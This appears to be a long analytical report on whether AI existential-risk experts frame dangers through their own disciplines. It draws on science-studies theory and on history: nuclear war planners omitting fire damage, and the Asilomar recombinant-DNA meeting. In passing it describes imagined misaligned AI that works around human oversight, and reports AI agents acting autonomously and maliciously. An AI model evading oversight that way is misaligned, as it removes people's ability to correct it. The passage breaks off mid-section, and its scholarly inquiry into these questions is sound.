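# Existential-risk experts as forecasters: the charge that they imagine risks to fit their own expertise

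## What is the charge, and against whom is it made?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about such risks by 2001, and *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of him, notes that nanotechnology and machine intelligence were already on the list. Robert Oppenheimer, Leo Szilard and other physicists behind the atomic bomb had already raised the alarm after the Second World War. Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that scientists have stayed involved with the subject ever since, for instance through the Pugwash conferences and the Doomsday Clock.

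Extinction is easy enough to define, but a "loss of prospects" is harder because someone has to decide which prospects count. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique from inside the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) judged the field's methods not yet fit for purpose. A later version adds that a definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values.

The existential-risk community consists of the researchers, forecasters, funders and organisations that study existential risks. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Members who worry about AI often give a probability, nicknamed p(doom), that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster.

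Estimates of the chance that AI leads to "doom" vary widely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists 50% for Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the problem systematically. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the figure below the odds of an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*. These people are also not all estimating the same thing, since "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says 10% to 25%, but his figure covers anything that goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including harm that people or states do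 with AI.

Much of the criticism in this report comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make, trust and govern scientific knowledge and technology. When STS scholars meet a confident claim, they ask who made it, with what tools and for which audience. They ask this about true claims as well as false ones, so explaining where a belief came from doesn't by itself show whether it is true.

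### The argument, step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the charge runs like this:

1. The evidence on whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe is thin.
2. The public and its governments want answers anyway.
3. Experts supply the answers, and where the evidence runs out they fill the gap with the concepts, methods and typical problems of their own field.
4. So the dangers they describe fit what they already know, and other experts would have described other dangers.

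Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that the evidence is thin. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that there is no historical data and no standard method for calculating p(doom), so each estimate rests on one person's judgement about timelines, technical difficulty and governance. There is some evidence, however. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, along with the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Evidence about how AI systems misbehave is growing, but the step from misbehaviour to extinction still rests mostly on argument.

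On the second premise, Grundmann's *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them* distinguishes scientists, who analyse a situation, from experts, whom people typically ask "what should we do?" Scientific facts alone don't settle that question, so anyone who answers it has to draw on something else as well. The charge is about where that something else comes from.

The charge depends on the third premise, that experts look through a disciplinary lens, meaning that the habits of their field make some dangers easier to see than others. The most direct support comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. These papers define a dangerous AI by abilities drawn largely from engineering and information processing. Most of their authors are computer scientists and engineers, with some analytical philosophers, and almost none of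 the papers discuss the chips, money or politics on which AI development depends.

That pattern is real, but it has limits as evidence. Bareis and colleagues took their papers from two databases of indexed journals, and they say that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate and that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. More importantly, papers by computer scientists show how computer scientists write, but the conclusion also depends on how other people would have filled the same gap.

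The conclusion also doesn't imply that the danger is unreal or that the estimates are too high. Bareis and colleagues go further and call the scenarios "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise, but a study of background assumptions can't support that claim on its own.

### Who makes the charge, and who stands accused

No single author seems to have put forward the whole argument. It is a composite, and its parts come from people with different targets.

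Bareis and colleagues are mainly talking about academic authors. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), an STS team at University College London, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and object to asking experts for extinction probabilities at all. They think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Stilgoe, a member of that team, had already made the more political complaint that people are imagining AI's risks in ways that serve a "technoscientific elite", in *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (2024). The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, criticises people who work in the industry and argues that their jobs make them less reliable commentators.

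In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos singles out two celebrities, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. This criticism fits badly with the charge that engineers who know AI and not much else project the working concepts of AI research onto the future. Hawking can hardly have done that if he had never done any AI research. Both criticisms can be fair, but a critic who makes both needs to say which one applies to whom.

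Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to what people inside those companies think, but says that other parts of Coxon's message are speculative or outside Coxon's expertise.

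### Four different claims

People who say that experts "imagine risks to fit their expertise" may mean any of four things, and one example can hold them all.

A machine-learning researcher writes objectives, which are formulas that score a system's behaviour so that training can push the score up. She knows that a cleaning robot scored on how little dirt its camera records may learn to cover the camera. If a journalist asks her how AI could end humanity, she might describe the same fault on a larger scale. A system far more capable than people pursues a badly specified objective, and people die because the objective gave their survival no weight. The famous version is Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes a more sober version, in which an imperfectly aligned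 system works around human oversight and remakes the Earth's environment, indifferent to whether humans survive.

The critic says that the expert studies bad objectives in AI because her training taught her about objectives, and that a lawyer or an economist would have picked a different risk. One could test this by giving people from different fields the same list of risks and comparing their rankings. Ideally, the study would also follow people from before their training, since those who already worry about AI may choose to study it.

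Some anecdotes support the charge. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, observes that the scientifically literate people who fear a climate apocalypse and those who fear an AI apocalypse are almost completely separate groups. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, announced a move into AI safety, and founded an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Gowers joined its advisory panel and agrees that mathematical training suits people to the work. Tsimerman seems to fit the charge, except that he doesn't claim the part he can work on is the most important. He openly says a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than better mathematical foundations.

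Larger studies can have this problem too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered ratings from 272 specialists and warns that these specialists may be especially worried about their own sub-areas. But each specialist rated only those sub-areas, so the ratings can't show whether outsiders would have worried less.

**She describes the mechanism in her field's terms.** A political scientist might tell the same story as a failure of oversight, and ask who deployed the system, who profited and who had the power to switch it off. To support this claim, critics would have to show that descriptions of the same event vary with the describer's field, and that each leaves out something that matters. Technical vocabulary alone proves little, since a structural engineer explains a fallen bridge in terms of loads and is usually right. The paperclip story also came from a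 philosopher, which is slightly awkward for the critics, though they could answer that Bostrom borrowed the engineers' way of thinking.

**She overstates the probability.** Suppose she says 20%. To show that this is too high, one needs to compare it with outcomes, the record of similar forecasts by similar people, or the estimates of a group with a better record. Neither of the previous claims provides such a comparison. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, asserts that domain experts (people with recognised experience in the subject of a forecast) "consistently overestimate risks emanating from their field", and attributes the finding to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. If the forecasting record supports this finding, it is relevant evidence, but most forecasts with known outcomes concern events a few years away, and extinction is a very different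 sort of question.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, Hinton and LeCun come from the same area of computer science and wrote a well-known review of deep learning together in 2015, with Yoshua Bengio. Hinton's estimate is 50% and LeCun's is well below 1%, so their shared training can't determine their estimates. Second, a narrow focus can lower an estimate as well as raise it. If our researcher thinks only about bad objectives, she will miss every route to catastrophe through war or politics, and her total may be too low.

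**She gains from being believed.** Her subject attracts grants, and her employer looks like the maker of the most powerful technology on Earth. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that such talk encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The critic has to show both that the gain exists and that the expert holds the belief because of it. The best evidence would come from cases in which an expert's belief conflicts with her interest, or in which her estimate changes when her interest does.

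Such cases point both ways. *He who fights monsters and AI* describes AI leaders who trust their own future superintelligence to save humanity and are certain that a rival's would destroy it, as one would expect if self-interest shaped their beliefs. On the other side, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. The chief executives are harder to interpret. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all mentioned odds of about 10% to 25% and kept building. They may not mean what they say, or each may think that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead.

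This last claim is also the hardest to answer, though it is the easiest to make. Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers at AI Impacts, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that criticism of her team for being effective altruists is "probably hard to head off". She points instead to her own writing on the counterarguments to AI extinction. The same suspicion applies to the critics. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should turn from speculative future risks to "sociotechnical" ones, the kind that STS departments study. They may well be right, but the logic of the charge implies that their training led them to this conclusion too.

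### Why the question matters now

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated a warning of human extinction to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues note that the Center for AI Safety, which had organised that warning, helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of advanced models and made companies liable for harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and at the Paris summit of 2025 policymakers moved away from the subject of extinction, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Coxon then resigned, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. It says that p(doom) has become a gut-level question for lawmakers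 and investors.

People use numerical estimates of existential risk in further calculations. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the probability of doom into four components so that economists can use it in a growth model, but describes its values for them as "rough numerical guesses", since nobody had yet asked experts for the components. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, about a thousandth of the world's population. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1% is a guess, so the eight million is too. Bareis and colleagues worry that such figures seem objective and turn the people who produce them into "experts" on the future.

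Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk the way we check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can count how many were wet. Humanity has never gone extinct, and if it did, nobody would be left to check the estimates. That makes it tempting to judge the forecasters by their backgrounds instead.

Some people inside the community take this criticism seriously. In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) is very concerned about existential risk from AI, but has a good deal of sympathy for the argument that estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. She thinks that science earns trust through strict standards for admitting evidence. But those standards also slow it down. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's estimate scientists took about eighty more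 years to reach a consensus.

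## Why would experts see danger through their own field?

Climate scientists eventually answered Arrhenius's question through measurement, though it took decades. Some other factual questions would require measurements that take more time or money than anyone has. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific" because people can ask them in the language of science but science can't answer them. Weinberg had run Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American reactor research.

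### Questions that science cannot answer

One of Weinberg's examples is the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses show that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, roughly what regulators at the time allowed the public in a year, should raise the rate by half a percent. Testing this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would require about eight billion mice. Even at 60% confidence, it would require 195 million.

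Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers list the sequences of component failures that could cause one, combine the known failure rates, and get about one accident in ten million years of operation. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the list includes every way a reactor might fail. Nobody can test the figure either, because a thousand reactors would have to run for ten thousand years before even one accident was expected. Estimates of p(doom) that multiply the probabilities of several steps have the same two weaknesses.

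Weinberg thought that scientists' main duty in these debates was to say where science ends. He admitted that they often don't. When John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin fought most other nuclear scientists over low-level radiation, neither side would say that the question was unresolvable. He also noticed that once the public starts to discuss an unlikely accident, it comes to seem more plausible than the cautious expert who first described it had intended. But he didn't want the public to keep quiet, because he believed that public pressure had probably made American reactors safer.

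A letter to *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The difference matters for AI, where researchers can test today's systems but not those that don't exist yet. In Weinberg's own example of a boundary that moved, engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the original limit, so regulators could set the limit much closer to zero, where everyone agreed there was no danger.

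In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, the philosophers of science Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) later described a wider class of problems, in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Their diagram plots uncertainty against the stakes of the decision. Where both are low, standard methods work well enough, and they call the activity applied science. At intermediate levels comes professional consultancy, the work of doctors and senior engineers, which depends on personal judgement. They say nobody should expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complicated plant. Where either uncertainty or the stakes are very high, the problem requires what they call post-normal science.

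Their main example is sea-level rise. Planners have to decide whether to rebuild harbour cities and move people long before the forecasts are reliable, and waiting for all the facts would be a reckless choice too. They also warn that the best numbers in many studies of industrial risk "may simply be guesses collected from experts", which a computer then turns into what looks like a prediction.

Funtowicz and Ravetz say that Weinberg's problems differed from ordinary applied science only in scale or feasibility. This is a little unfair, since his list included questions of value, such as which research deserves money. Their remedy goes further than his. They want an "extended peer community", in which everybody with a stake in the issue helps to check the evidence. Local residents, for example, were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of what became known as Lyme disease. They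 argue that specialists miss such things because their training and employment incline them towards abstract ideas of what counts as a real problem.

But people with a stake can be misled too. In *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen (2005) points out that the American public had faced numerous media campaigns about climate change since the early 1990s, an important part of them started by political interests. Inviting more people into the discussion may just bring in the views of whoever paid for the loudest campaign.

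### Training

This explains why there is a gap in the evidence, but not yet why an expert would fill it with ideas from her own field rather than being cautious or relying on what she read in the newspaper.

The simplest explanation is habit. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan described a "law of the instrument", which he illustrated with a small boy who, given a hammer, finds that everything he meets needs hitting. Kaplan was criticizing scientists who formulate problems to suit the techniques they are good at. Half a century earlier, the economist Thorstein Veblen wrote about "trained incapacity", in which experience stops people from noticing things outside their own work. His example was businessmen whose long practice at making money left them unable to see how industry makes goods.

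Students learn on problems that their field's methods can solve, and their teachers reward them for recognising such problems quickly. When they later meet an unfamiliar problem, they look for features they know, find some, and apply those methods. Their colleagues had the same training, so they don't notice what has been left out. Weinberg ends his article with a remark by the political theorist Harold Laski, who said in 1930 that experts tend to neglect any evidence that doesn't come from their own ranks.

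A well-known experiment on this question studied managers rather than scientists. In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives the same long description of a steel company and asked them to name its most important problem, thinking about the company as a whole. Five of the six who worked in sales named sales, compared with five of the other seventeen.

That is a big difference in a very small group, and the sales executives may have gone into sales because they already thought it mattered most. When James Walsh studied a different group of managers in the 1980s, their backgrounds predicted much less. A more basic objection is that training also helps experts notice real dangers. A toxicologist who suspects poison is following her training, but she may also be the only person in the room able to recognize a real poisoning. The theory also does little to explain why experts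 who share a training, such as Hinton and LeCun, disagree completely.

### Competition over problems

Experts may see danger through their own field out of habit, but they may also have a motive. In the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning an accepted claim to diagnose and treat a class of problems. A professional diagnoses a case by fitting it into a category her profession recognises, then treats it with a remedy from that category. If the right remedy isn't obvious, she has to work it out from the diagnosis, which Abbott calls inference. A profession needs some difficult inference to survive. Clients don't need a professional if the diagnosis makes the remedy obvious to anyone, and they will go elsewhere if the reasoning never leads to a cure. Abstract knowledge also helps a profession expand, because its members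 can redescribe a neighbouring profession's problems in their own terms.

Abbott's best example is ordinary unhappiness in the United States, which several professions treated in turn, though people were presumably unhappy in much the same ways throughout. For much of the nineteenth century, people took it to the clergy. Then neurologists diagnosed many of the same complaints as nervous exhaustion and prescribed rest or electricity. In the early twentieth century psychiatrists, who until then had mostly run asylums, began treating it with psychotherapy, and clergymen began to borrow psychiatric ideas for their own counselling.

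Joseph Gusfield, another sociologist, had described something similar in public life. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a group "owns" a problem if it has the power to tell the public what the problem is and what to do about it. Gusfield studied drink-driving, which American safety organisations and officials blamed on reckless individuals and proposed to reduce through policing and persuasion. They could have asked why cars protected their passengers so badly, or why people had no way to get home from a bar except by driving. Gusfield didn't deny that drunk drivers cause crashes, but he wanted to know how one cause among several had come to be treated as the whole problem. He also noticed that groups sometimes work hard to avoid owning a problem, as the drinks industry did with drink-driving.

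If Abbott is right, we would expect experts to stress the dangers they can treat. This is roughly what happened at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Sundaram recounts that molecular biologists there defined the hazards of recombinant DNA as a technical problem with a technical fix and left biological warfare off the agenda.

But professional interest is an unreliable explanation. In *One world or two?*, Sundqvist, Gasper and colleagues (2017) discuss Thomas Gieryn's idea of "boundary work", in which scientists separate science from politics partly to protect their own authority. They add that science advisers want to be close to policymakers, since that makes them relevant. So a wish for authority can explain why a scientist gets involved in politics as well as it explains why she stays out.

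AI poses a similar difficulty for the theory. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his field has a cure, and he wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. A profession trying to win clients would not normally tell them that it can't help. An unsolved problem can be a good reason to fund more research, so a defender of the theory could reply that admitting the lack of a cure also serves professional ambition. But if having a cure and lacking one both count as evidence of ambition, the theory no longer predicts anything. And even a profession that does want the work may deserve to get it, since the belief that appendicitis needs surgery often benefits patients as well as surgeons.

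### Models outside the conditions they were built for

Weinberg mentioned in 1972 that, until recently, Soviet engineers had built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells because they thought an accident that would need one was not credible. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was a different type, but it had no containment shell either. Within days, rain had washed radioactive caesium onto the sheep-farming hills of Cumbria in north-west England.

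Government scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. When ministers restricted the movement and slaughter of Cumbrian sheep in June, they told farmers the ban would last about three weeks. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, traced the mistake to the scientists' having relied on knowledge of lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. Much of the Cumbrian upland is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so grass absorbs it, sheep eat the grass, and their droppings return it to the ground. The farmers didn't know the chemistry either, but they knew about sheep. When scientists fenced some into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would bind the caesium, the farmers warned them that hill sheep do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists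 later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

Scientists can make this mistake without being greedy or stupid. They develop a model that works in one kind of place, and because all its users work in similar places, they stop mentioning the conditions it depends on. When they apply it somewhere else and the results don't fit, they suspect a delay or a local oddity before they suspect the model. In Cumbria, the error made the scientists too reassuring. If the case is used against AI researchers, borrowed assumptions could also have made their estimates of the risk too low.

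Wynne's study became a standard example of "lay expertise", an idea that Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among physicists, thinks did real damage. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he says it led some analysts to justify vaccine scares, as if folk wisdom were equal to scientific understanding. He thinks people outside the expert community should contribute if they have something special to offer, such as a narrow body of experience. The Cumbrian farmers clearly qualify, because they were experts on hill sheep. It is less clear who their equivalent would be for an AI catastrophe, which nobody has experienced. The scientists in Cumbria could also measure the sheep, and the measurements exposed their mistake within weeks.

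### Sound facts that don't add up

In Wynne's case somebody was wrong, but Daniel Sarewitz's *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) examines disputes in which both sides may have their facts right. A complicated problem involves more facts than one discipline can study, so each discipline selects those its methods can reach. That selection tends to go along with certain values. Ecologists study how a disturbance spreads through a system, which makes them alert to unintended effects. Molecular biologists alter particular genes and watch what happens, which makes control look more achievable. Political opponents then pick the science that suits them, and further research gives both sides more to pick from. In *Science and Environmental Policy*, Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity", and he told the International Science Council that it produces "a profusion of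 truths" that people can use to support different values.

His argument draws on genetically modified crops, among other cases. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela of the University of California, Berkeley, announced that traditional maize in Oaxaca, Mexico, contained fragments of DNA from modified varieties, presumably because of cross-pollination. They also reported that the fragments appeared at different places in the genome. East Bay Express' *Kernels of Truth* suggests the second finding may have been more important, because it undercut the idea that genetic engineering is an exact science.

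Molecular biologists attacked the method behind the claim about the genome because it could easily produce false results. In 2002 Nature announced that the evidence had not been strong enough to justify publishing the paper. Many ecologists were more concerned that foreign genes had reached the fields at all, and several of the critics accepted that this had probably happened. On Sarewitz's reading, the two groups were largely asking different questions, with the molecular biologists asking whether the laboratory work was sound and the ecologists asking what would happen to a crop that nobody fully controls.

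Part of the dispute, however, was about whether a laboratory method worked, which further tests can settle. The case also involved money and politics, not only discipline. Chapela had publicly opposed a large research agreement between Berkeley and the biotechnology company Novartis, and some of his critics had links to the department that benefited from it.

Ecologists and molecular biologists do not always end up on opposite sides. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* describes a food co-operative in northern Indiana that had both kinds of biologist as members. They agreed with each other about genetically modified crops, and the other members disagreed with them. This is only one co-operative, but it suggests that the pattern in Sarewitz's example depends on which ecologists one asks, and about what.

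### The certainty trough

The theories so far are about which dangers experts see. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, asked instead how people's certainty depends on their distance from the work.

MacKenzie (1990), in *Inventing Accuracy*, studied how Americans came to believe that their nuclear missiles would land where they were aimed. Nobody could check this properly. Test missiles flew over the Pacific, while missiles fired in a war would have crossed the Arctic, so any figure for their accuracy involved some extrapolation. MacKenzie drew a curve with distance from the making of knowledge along the bottom and uncertainty up the side:

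- Closest in are the people who produce the knowledge, such as the engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems. They are fairly uncertain, because they remember every awkward result and every assumption.
- Next come people who are committed to the technology but only use the knowledge, such as officers and officials in the missile programme. They see the final figure without the arguments behind it, and they have the fewest doubts. This is the trough.
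- Furthest out are people who are hostile to the programme or committed to a rival technology. Their uncertainty is the highest of all. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, preferred crewed bombers and made the unreliability of missiles a campaign issue, as a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), recalls.

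In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), MacKenzie turned this into a general claim. He argued that trust in a technology doesn't simply increase with closeness to it, from fear among ignorant people to the greatest trust among those who work most closely with it.

Collins had reached a similar idea, which he calls "distance lends enchantment", by watching physicists search for gravitational waves. Collins (1997), in *Expertise*, says that scientists at the research front know the many points at which an experiment or argument could be wrong, while people further away are more certain because they don't know how complicated the research is. He told Physics Today that, from a distance, science looks more decisively perfect "or wrong". This explains Goldwater's position rather better than MacKenzie's curve does, because a politician who campaigns against missiles may be very uncertain that they work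 but can still be quite certain that they don't.

A related complaint in the blog post is that the horizontal axis measures two things. The first part of the axis measures closeness to the work, but the difference between a missile officer and a supporter of bombers is political.

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) applied the certainty trough to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. Much of it fitted. Researchers knew the problems and were cautious, and prospective users of the technology were more hopeful. But the same researchers made confident promises when they needed investment. The trough also narrowed over the years as disappointing results became known and fewer people remained certain. A survey that questions people once, in one role, could miss both kinds of change.

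Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, raises a more damaging objection. She found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, because many groups contribute to a single model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. If so, closeness to a model doesn't reliably produce doubt, and can produce the kind of blindness Veblen had in mind.

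### Where the theories disagree

These theories don't all predict the same behaviour from a machine-learning researcher who worries about badly specified objectives. Abbott's theory predicts that she will stress bad objectives because her field offers a way to fix them, and play down dangers it can't address, such as a war between great powers. She should do this most when other professions are competing for the same attention and money. If training is the cause, she will stress bad objectives whether or not anyone can fix them, and she will say the same to a friend as to a parliamentary committee. Neither theory predicts someone like Tsimerman, who is moving into technical safety work while saying that a treaty would do more good.

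Sarewitz's argument implies that disagreements between fields should often persist despite further research. Wynne's case suggests that experts may make errors wherever a system differs from those on which they developed their ideas, and that they could either overestimate or underestimate the danger.

MacKenzie's trough predicts how sure a researcher will be of a given claim, not which danger she will choose. If the claim is that an AI system works as its maker says, the engineers who build it should have more doubts than the executives who sell it, and those doubts might make the engineers more worried about catastrophe. If the claim is that AI will probably kill everyone, the safety researchers who produce the estimates should be less sure of it than the campaigners and donors who repeat them. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the trough when they predict that people close to AI will be more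 uncertain than people one stage removed, and they conclude that we should be sceptical of anyone with a political or financial stake. That advice is sensible, but it applies to executives who promise that AI is safe as well as to those who warn of extinction.

A critic who can switch between theories can explain anything a researcher says. The critic can call her a promoter if she is certain, or say that makers usually talk that way if she is doubtful. If she can treat the danger she describes, the critic can say she wants the work, and if she can't, that her training has blinded her to other dangers. To test the charge, the critic has to choose a theory before looking at the answers and say which answers would count against it.

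## What happened when experts warned about earlier technologies?

We can't run that test properly on old warnings, because anyone who studies one already knows how it turned out. But we can compare what the experts expected with what happened, which nobody can yet do for an AI catastrophe.

### Nuclear weapons and the missing fires

A nuclear explosion over a city destroys buildings by both blast and fire. For half a century, American nuclear war planners counted the blast damage but left out the fire damage. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden asked how they could have done so after Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima had burned.

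Her explanation is that the Air Force looked at the problem through an organisational frame. The historian Thomas Hughes (2006) explains in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* that such a frame determines what an organisation counts as a problem, how it tries to solve the problem, and what it requires of a solution. American commanders in the Second World War aimed, at least officially, at particular factories and bases, so their analysts wanted to know what would knock one down. The physicist Harold Brode (2005) recalls in *Book Review on Fire* that civil engineers helped to develop the targeting methods and that no comparable fire experts took part. The surveyors who went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki were told to measure blast damage, and some were annoyed that fire had spoiled the evidence.

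By the early 1950s the analysts had a numerical scale for how well each kind of target would withstand blast. It worked fairly well, and nuclear tests improved it. In March 1953 the testers blew apart a house in the Nevada desert, after making it highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast. The analysts learned a lot about blast from tests like this but very little about fire, which came to look unpredictable by comparison.

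Some people did notice that nuclear planners were leaving out fire damage. Burr (2004), *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, collects declassified documents on the subject. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, expected a five-megaton bomb to cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion. When the military produced its first joint plan for nuclear war in 1960, George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised President Eisenhower on science, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that it counted only blast. Burke had another reason to dislike the plan, which he saw as an Air Force power grab. The planners concluded in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur".

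During the 1980s Brode and his colleagues worked out a way to predict fire damage, which they thought could be as reliable as blast predictions. In the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, a senior planner, cancelled the research. Colley considered fire "gravy" that just made everything worse, so he saw no particular need to measure it.

Eden thinks fire would at least double the damage from modern weapons. If so, the planners badly underestimated what a nuclear war would do because their view was too narrow, as in the case of the Cumbrian sheep. But the planners weren't warning anybody. They wanted to be sure of destroying their targets, and leaving out the fire must have seemed cautious. Eden (2004) points out in *City on Fire* that it also let them demand a far larger arsenal than they needed.

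Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who reviewed the book in 2005, objected that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s. He took Eden to be alleging a conspiracy and thought bureaucratic inertia was a better explanation. Brode also doubted there had been a conspiracy, but he agreed with Eden that the early plans might have looked different if people had put as much effort into fire as into blast. Both men can be right, since fire was hard to calculate and stayed hard partly because so few people worked on it. But that difficulty justified a wide range of estimates for fire damage, not the estimate of zero that the planners had in effect used.

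Hughes suspects that some officials found burning cities too horrible to contemplate, or feared what the public would think. Eden had looked for evidence of this but found no particular squeamishness.

It is still not clear how well anyone can predict these fires. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that existing models poorly capture how fires would start and spread in a city after a nuclear explosion, and that historical fires may be a bad guide to modern cities. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) concedes that she treated a disputed question as settled because Brode and another physicist, Theodore Postol, had convinced her. She also explains both sides' views by their training, which accounts equally well for the people she thinks were right and the people she thinks were wrong. Brode's camp analysed a burning city as one large event,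 while the sceptics used models in which fire spreads from place to place.

People from another field noticed that the smoke from such fires might do even more harm than the flames. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to its possible effects on the climate. A year later another team calculated that a large nuclear war could darken much of the Earth for long enough to ruin agriculture. The finding surprised the Defense Department's own scientists, according to Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*. Critics found many weak assumptions in the calculation, and more careful estimates of how much would burn allowed for much milder results. But the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) judges that the possibility has had little if any effect on American nuclear strategy. Uncertainty alone is a poor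 reason to give it so little weight.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried about what they might create. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 he and other leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

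Before then, people had discussed much broader worries. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg presented his plans. The students argued until midnight about human engineering and the control of behaviour, although Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the New York Times was still connecting the new technique with "armies of obedient slaves" in 1975.

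Berg got the discussion he wanted at Asilomar. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says the meeting was held to review the science and discuss how to deal with "potential biohazards". It recommended containment through secure laboratories and weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside them, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

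The organisers deliberately left weapons off the agenda. One of them, David Baltimore, opened the meeting by saying that the technique was possibly the most potent one for biological warfare, then said that the meeting wasn't designed to deal with that. A working group had drafted a call for a treaty against altering microorganisms for any military purpose. When participants asked what had happened to it, Baltimore said that the organisers had left it out on purpose, explaining that the meeting was split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry.

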